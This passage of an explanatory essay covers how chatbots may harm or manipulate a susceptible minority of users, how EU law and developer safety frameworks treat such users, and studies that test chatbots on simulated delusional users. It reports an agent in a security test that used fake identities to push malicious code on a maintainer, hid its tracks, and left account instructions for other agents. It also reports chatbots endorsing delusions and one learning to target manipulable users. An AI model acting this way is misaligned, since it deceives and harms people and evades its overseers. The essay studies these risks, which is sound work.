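If 1% of the people approached comply and 2% expose the attempt, the adversary succeeds a third of the time. If 10% expose it, the success rate falls to 9%. A longer list of targets doesn't improve these odds, because each additional approach also risks exposure. An adversary therefore gains more from approaches that people don't report than from additional targets. Private conversations with a chatbot may allow such approaches, unless the company that runs the chatbot monitors them.

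A misaligned AI that many people already used would find it much easier to identify users who are both easy to manipulate and in useful jobs. Users tell chatbots about their jobs and their troubles, and a small model trained by Williams and colleagues learned from feedback to tell which simulated users it could manipulate. But that model was rewarded for good ratings, not for finding users with useful jobs. This scenario therefore depends on a system with long-term plans of its own that give it a reason to look for both qualities in one person.

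### The agent and the software maintainer

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to manipulate a real person because of their position. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the attempt in its *Incident Report* (2026).

AISI tested seven models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to see the most the models could do. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

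In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

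Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agent's persistence with a hard task. In some runs a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but agents sometimes behaved this way even with correct instructions. According to the technical report, which Willison quotes on his blog, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. AISI found no resulting harm, and cautions that a few events under such unusual conditions can't show how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

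The case is legally significant partly because it is new. *For the General Counsel*, a commentary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes it as one of the first publicly disclosed incidents in which an agent tried to deceive identified real people. For premise 5, the case is evidence that a current model can identify who has the power to grant what it needs and pressure that person without instructions to do so. It isn't evidence that the model searched for susceptible people. The agent chose its target for that person's position, and the person it pressed hardest refused.

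A single refusal is weak evidence of how often others would refuse. If one maintainer in 100 would have approved the code, an agent that tried 300 similar projects would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided that no refusal warned the rest. Exposure limited the agent less than it would limit a spy, because an agent can discard an identity and make another. AISI's security monitoring led to the end of the campaign by detecting data leaving through the anonymity network Tor.

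The same incident also shows that copies of a model do not always act independently. One agent left public messages on the software platform GitHub offering to work with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them.

People have succeeded with a similar method. In March 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of the tool's maintainer, while other accounts, which investigators suspect were fake, complained about slow progress and urged him to share control. The maintainer, an unpaid volunteer, had written publicly that his ability to look after the project was limited, mostly because of long-term mental health problems. He eventually gave Jia Tan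 the access that made the backdoor possible. The maintainer was both vulnerable and in a position that mattered to an attacker, but the case doesn't show that his health made him easier to deceive. An overstretched maintainer in good health might also have welcomed the help.

Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports that after the AISI incident, security specialists warned about approval processes that depend on one person's judgement. If one maintainer in 100 would give in to manipulation, and two must approve each change independently, only one pair in 10,000 would let a malicious change through. But the agent's fake identities were meant to look like independent support, and a second reviewer who relaxes because other people seem to approve adds much less protection than one who decides independently.

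## How rules and safety tests treat the susceptible few

Like a persuasion experiment, a law or safety test can miss susceptible users if it is based only on a product's effect on a typical person. European consumer law has partly addressed this problem since 2005. The newer rules and tests for AI systems vary widely in how much they account for these users.

### The average consumer and the vulnerable consumer

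The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) prohibits business practices that are unfair to consumers. A practice is generally unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to "materially distort" the average consumer's behaviour. A practice does this if it impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision so much that they make a purchase or similar choice they otherwise wouldn't have made.

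The average consumer is an imaginary person who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, not a statistical average. Judges decide how this person would typically react, so a court can find a practice unfair without an experiment. But a sales pitch that works on only one customer in 1,000 will usually pass, because it wouldn't fool the average consumer.

The average-consumer standard has two exceptions. If a business aims a practice at a particular group, such as children, the court considers the average member of that group. The second exception, in Article 5(3) of the directive, applies even without such targeting. It covers practices likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", if the business could reasonably have foreseen this. The court then judges the practice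 by its effect on the average member of that group. Ondrejová (2025), in *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC*, calls this second exception a "corrective mechanism" to the standard.

Credulity is close to what this debate calls susceptibility, and a person can be credulous without being ill. But the group must be identifiable, and the unlucky users in Chandra and colleagues' simulation shared no trait that would identify them. The exception also considers the average member of the vulnerable group in place of the average consumer. If a chatbot seriously harmed one in 280 of the young adults who score high for psychosis risk, the average member of that group would still be unharmed. The directive also covers only commercial decisions, so it might apply to a chatbot that persuades a lonely user to buy an expensive subscription, but probably not to one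 that persuades him to stop seeing his family.

### What the AI Act prohibits

The EU's AI Act covers more than purchases. Article 5 bans some uses of AI outright, and these bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

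Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation. It applies only if four conditions all hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques materially distort the behaviour of a person or group, or have that objective.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

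The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, interpret "purposefully" to cover some manipulation that nobody intended. They include systems that learn to manipulate by gaming human feedback, as Williams and colleagues' model did. They exclude manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided that the company has taken suitable precautions. It is unclear whether the guidelines cover ordinary sycophancy.

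Under the guidelines, authorities start by assessing the average individual in the affected group, to stay consistent with consumer law. They may also consider specific individuals where the average is hard to assess or unhelpful, for instance when a system tailors its manipulation to each person. In one of the Commission's examples, a wellness chatbot encourages people to exercise without rest or water. The ban would apply if the company could reasonably expect "certain users" to follow this advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and took no precautions. The example sets no minimum number of users, so it comes close to protecting a susceptible minority in its own right.

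Whether harm is "significant" depends on the case. The Commission lists severity, duration, reversibility, the number of people affected and their vulnerability as considerations. It also accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly. Harm that would be minor for most people may be significant for a child or a person with a disability.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban has the same requirements of distorted behaviour and significant harm, but doesn't require a manipulative or deceptive technique. The act's preamble uses a definition of disability as a long-term impairment, and gives extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority as examples of a social or economic situation.

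A user who has had schizophrenia for years is therefore probably covered. Someone in a first manic episode, or on a third night without sleep after a death in the family, doesn't fit easily into any of the three categories and may have to rely on Article 5(1)(a). This gap is significant if patients are most vulnerable early in an illness, as the Tennessee records suggest.

The Commission also notes that a company may be unable to foresee that a user will become depressed because of events in his own life. That is fair about the depression itself, but it doesn't excuse how the chatbot then treats him. A company with a billion users can be sure that some of them will be in crisis next week, even if it can't foresee which ones.

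### Safety frameworks for advanced models

Frameworks for the most advanced models are mainly about catastrophes. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps developers comply with the AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of such models must always assess. It defines this as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Under this definition, a few susceptible users without power count only as part of a large population.

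The code has different rules for harm that has already happened. Developers who sign it agree to report serious incidents involving their models, and a single death or serious harm to one person's mental health can qualify. Harm to a few people may therefore count after a model's release but not in the assessment beforehand. According to EUbusiness, the Commission can enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

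Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing additional expected harm on a severe scale. "Systematically" seems to exclude influence that works on one person in 100,000, but "expected harm" could include it, because even a tiny chance of a catastrophe adds to the expected harm.

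OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, leaving it to the company's rules for how models should behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The framework's first version, from 2023, had tracked persuasion as a possible catastrophic risk. Its highest risk level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest, but a model far below that level could still harm a susceptible minority.

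The 2025 framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a chatbot that contributed to 50 deaths would fall well below its threshold. OpenAI's standard safety tests for new models already covered suicide and self-harm, and six months after the framework, the company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania. Covering susceptible users in product safety tests rather than in the framework for catastrophes makes sense for harm to the users themselves, but tests of how a chatbot comforts a distressed user may not show whether it would encourage that user to attack someone else.

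### Counting crises by law

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that run such chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. From July 2027, the companies must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals they made.

These counts will reveal some of the susceptible users, but they will be hard to interpret. A careful company will refer more users than a careless one with the same customers, so a high number could be a good sign. Referral counts also can't be converted to rates without the number of users. Like OpenAI's crisis signals, the reports will show how many people in distress used a chatbot, but not how many it influenced. The reporting duty also doesn't cover psychosis or mania.

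### Simulating vulnerable users

A test for tail effects has to include the kinds of user that an ordinary sample leaves out. Researchers can't ethically expose people in a crisis to a chatbot that might make them worse, so they mostly use simulated users instead. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six conversational aims, such as seeking permission for a risky decision, to make 30 simulated users, who each have repeated conversations with nine chatbots. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians wrote the scenarios, and the researchers varied how the teenager behaved and kept the other details the same. The clinicians also judged whether the simulated teenagers sounded realistic, without knowing which model had produced them.

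An average failure rate can hide harm to a small group of users. Suppose researchers test two chatbots on 30 kinds of user. The first gives harmful replies 2% of the time to every kind. The second gives them 60% of the time to one kind and never to the other 29. Both average 2% across the 30 kinds, so only separate results for each kind reveal the second chatbot's pattern, which is what learned targeting would look like.

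The worst result can also mislead. If the first chatbot has ten conversations with each of the 30 users, there is a 39% chance that at least one user will get two or more harmful replies, an apparent failure rate of at least 20%. The researchers would need to retest the worst-looking group in new conversations before concluding that the chatbot treats it differently.

Test conversations also have to be long enough for problems to develop. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) uses 20 turns because most of its pilot conversations had settled into a pattern by about 15. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) simulates a decline in which delusions emerge by the sixth turn and solidify by the ninth. Language models playing users may settle into a pattern much sooner than real people do, so such tests could miss problems that take longer to appear.

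### Tests built on real transcripts

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) use real chat logs instead of simulated users. The logs, mostly of conversations with GPT-4o, come from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers give another model part of a conversation and have it write the next reply. Each test uses the original conversation, so the new model's replies never change what the user writes next. A language model then scores each reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring romantic affection.

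When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation history, models failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Newer and larger models were not always better. GPT-5.4 showed far less delusional behaviour than GPT-4o, but in Anthropic's Claude family, romantic and similar relationship behaviour rose from 13.6% in the small Haiku 4.5 to 27.0% in the larger Opus 4.7.

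Every model did better than the original chatbots on delusional behaviour, partly because of how the researchers chose the conversations. The original replies showed delusional behaviour 86.2% of the time, but when the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, the figure was 50.3%. They had selected conversations that had gone badly, some of them by chance, so a second model would tend to do better on them even if it were no better overall.

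A model may also recognise a crisis without responding well to it. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who gradually became psychotic. Four models never treated his condition as a clinical matter. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated it as one from day 21, but never suggested that he stop or limit their conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised a possible illness on day 3 and recommended stepping away from the chatbot on 28 of the 30 days.

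Sterna and colleagues call Haiku's response premature because the early messages described only mild oddities. They didn't test a healthy user for comparison, so the experiment can't show how often Haiku would tell a tired student to seek psychiatric help. They also ran only one conversation per model, and the scripted user sent his next message regardless of the model's reply. A real person who got the same warning every day might listen, or might switch to a chatbot that agreed with him.

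### OpenAI's results on hard cases

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement compares an updated GPT-5 with earlier models on conversations chosen for their difficulty. An automated test checked whether replies followed OpenAI's own guidelines. Mental health professionals separately compared the new model's replies with GPT-4o's.

| Type of conversation | Compliant, earlier GPT-5 | Compliant, updated GPT-5 | Cut in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
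|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The error rates in the first row come from examples that OpenAI selected as likely to produce bad replies, and OpenAI warns that they don't represent average use. The selection may also exaggerate the improvement. If OpenAI found these examples by looking for an earlier model's failures, a new model would look better partly by chance, an effect that Moore and colleagues' second run of GPT-4o shows. OpenAI estimates that undesired replies about psychosis and similar conditions fell by 65% in actual use, compared with 89% in the automated test (from 73% to 8%).

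The clinicians found a smaller improvement still, but they compared the update with GPT-4o rather than the earlier GPT-5, so their figures and the automated ones don't necessarily conflict. They agreed with each other about whether a reply was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair. An automated score of 92% therefore looks more precise than the clinicians' judgement it is meant to reflect. Two clinicians who each rejected replies at random would agree 50% of the time if they rejected half of them, and 68% of the time if they rejected a fifth (0.8² + 0.2²). The announcement doesn't give the share the clinicians rejected, so it is hard to judge how much better than chance they did.

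A chatbot that does well on a test of single replies may still pose a considerable risk to heavy users, because a low chance of harm per reply adds up over many replies. If 1% of replies to someone in a crisis are harmful and each reply is independent, a person who receives 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one harmful reply (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). OpenAI says its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations, but only monitoring after release can show how often real users have such conversations and how they end.

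### Five chatbots and one simulated delusion

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested whether a long delusional conversation changes how a chatbot behaves. One of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. Lee gradually became convinced that reality was a computer simulation and that he could edit it. By the end, the chatbot had taken a name and claimed to be conscious, and it was helping him document the evidence.

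The researchers then gave this conversation to five other models as if those models had written the earlier replies, and added a new message from Lee, such as one saying he wanted to stop his medication or cut off his family. They also tested most of these messages after only the first 50 turns, and with no earlier conversation. Human raters, who didn't know which model they were reading, scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviours such as accepting the delusion, and for safe ones such as directing Lee to outside help.

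GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had average risk scores between 1.5 and 1.9. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant scored below 0.3. GPT-4o's score rose as the conversation got longer, from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all of it. With part of the history, it encouraged Lee to hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. The two safer models responded more safely with the long history than without it. When Lee asked for help with a letter telling his family about the simulation, GPT-5.2 declined to present it as fact but offered to help him write that he was overwhelmed and needed support.

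On average across the five models, the length of the history had no significant effect on the safety scores, because declines in some models offset improvements in others.

The safer models' improvement seems to conflict with Moore and colleagues' finding that longer histories worsened some of GPT-5.4's replies, but both the models and the conversations differ. Lee's history clearly shows a man losing touch with reality. Real logs may instead contain long ordinary stretches in which a model adopts the user's manner without detecting anything alarming, which would make the gradual cases more dangerous.

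Nicholls and colleagues tested only one fictional user and usually collected one reply to each message. Their scores rate the chatbots' replies and don't measure how those replies would affect a person. But they show that one chatbot can stay safe at the end of a conversation that made another dangerous. In 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Nicholls argues that it is therefore reasonable to hold AI companies to a higher standard. He also suggests that a chatbot may more easily lead people into false beliefs if they feel close to it, so features that increase intimacy could increase the risk.

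### Adjusting replies to a delusion score

A developer can protect susceptible users by finding them and answering them differently, or by making the chatbot safer for everybody. OpenAI does both. ChatGPT detects sensitive conversations and passes them to safer models. It also reminds people to take breaks during long sessions, which doesn't require knowing their mental state.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes a detector that works within a conversation. A second model checks the exchange for signs that the user is emotionally dependent on the chatbot, believes it is sentient, or believes in a spiritual mission. It then gives the chatbot guidance on how to reply.

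In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler signal. They built simulated users from the posts of 1,166 people who had written often in Reddit communities about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices. A small language model imitated each person's style in 34-turn conversations with GPT-5 or one of two smaller models. After each message from the simulated user, software estimated from 0 to 1 how much the language resembled posts about delusions. This score normally rose by about 0.02 per turn, but it fell by about 0.02 per turn when the researchers gave the chatbot the current score before each reply. Given the score, the chatbots became more cautious and stopped elaborating on the user's ideas, without any retraining.

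That is a large change for an intervention that takes little effort, but it is a change in how one model writes to another. The simulated user probably takes its tone partly from the chatbot, so a calmer chatbot gets calmer replies. A real person might write more calmly and still believe just as much. The researchers also used the score both as the intervention and as the main measure of its success. They partly addressed this by having two people judge 100 conversations, and their judgements mostly matched the expected pattern.

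The scoring software would raise many false alarms among ordinary users, as any test for something rare does. In a test on Reddit posts, it found 88% of the delusion-related ones, and 94% of its flags were correct. Assuming half of those posts were delusion-related, about 99 of 100 flags would be wrong in a group where only 0.07% of people wrote such posts. A false alarm matters little if it only makes the next reply more careful, but a great deal if it locks an account or alerts the police.

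### The cost of knowing who is susceptible

Even an accurate detector intrudes on privacy, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with a short story hasn't agreed to a psychiatric assessment. Shimgekar and colleagues say that people should know and consent to what a system infers about them, and that its scores could be misused, for instance for targeted advertising.

A stored score meant to protect susceptible people would also be valuable to the scammers Herley described, who struggle to find rare victims. If a stolen list of scores raised the share of targets who would pay from one in 10,000 to one in 100, a scammer could profit even if each victim paid about a hundredth as much.

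The developer could calculate the score during a conversation, use it for the next reply and then delete it. That leaves less data to steal, but the developer then can't notice a user's slow decline over several weeks or count how many people are affected. Banning scores wouldn't stop a chatbot from responding to signs of susceptibility. Williams and colleagues' model learned to do this from feedback, without being given a score. A detector that engineers can inspect may be safer than an ability that a model has acquired unnoticed, as long as the results are kept from people who would misuse them.

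Safeguards for everyone avoid these problems. Making a chatbot less sycophantic requires no information about who is ill, and it protects people who hide their symptoms as well as those who are merely unlucky. Whether it prevents more harm than a targeted safeguard depends on three quantities. Let *t* be the share of the people at risk whom a detector finds, *v* the share of harm that special treatment prevents among them, and *u* the share of harm that a universal safeguard prevents among everyone at risk. The targeted safeguard prevents more harm only if

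*t* × *v* > *u*.

A detector that finds 80% of the people at risk and prevents half of the harm to them prevents 40% of the total harm, more than a universal safeguard that prevents 30%. If the detector finds only half of the people at risk, it prevents 25%, less than the universal safeguard. At the start of a conversation, a detector finds almost none of the people who are at risk only because that conversation happens to go badly.

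A safeguard applied to everyone has to be mild enough for users who aren't susceptible to accept. Novelists want a chatbot to explore the idea that reality is a simulation, and most people don't want a warning about their mental health in the middle of a game. If a safer chatbot is also colder, the people it is meant to protect may leave for a more agreeable one. Sterna and colleagues' results suggest that it needn't be colder. Once Claude Opus 4.5 had recognised the illness, it was nearly as supportive as the GPT-5.1 models, yet it told the user to step away on 23 of the 30 days. However, the researchers' ratings of support weren't very reliable.

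Few researchers have compared universal safeguards directly. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues describe a trial with nine simulated users. Each has three 12-turn conversations, one with repeated grounding prompts, one with a single safety instruction and one with neither. A trial of 27 conversations can help identify which approach to test on a larger scale, but it is too small to estimate how much harm that approach would prevent.

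A developer can combine the two kinds of safeguard by making the chatbot less sycophantic for everyone and reserving special treatment for people who say plainly that they are in danger or plan to hurt someone. A user who writes that he is an assassin, as Chail did, has disclosed his state of mind, so the chatbot can respond with little guessing. The special treatment leaves out people who show only indirect signs, such as a growing sense of mission or several nights without sleep. Nicholls and colleagues point to earlier studies in which chatbots also handled indirect signs worse than open statements of a crisis.
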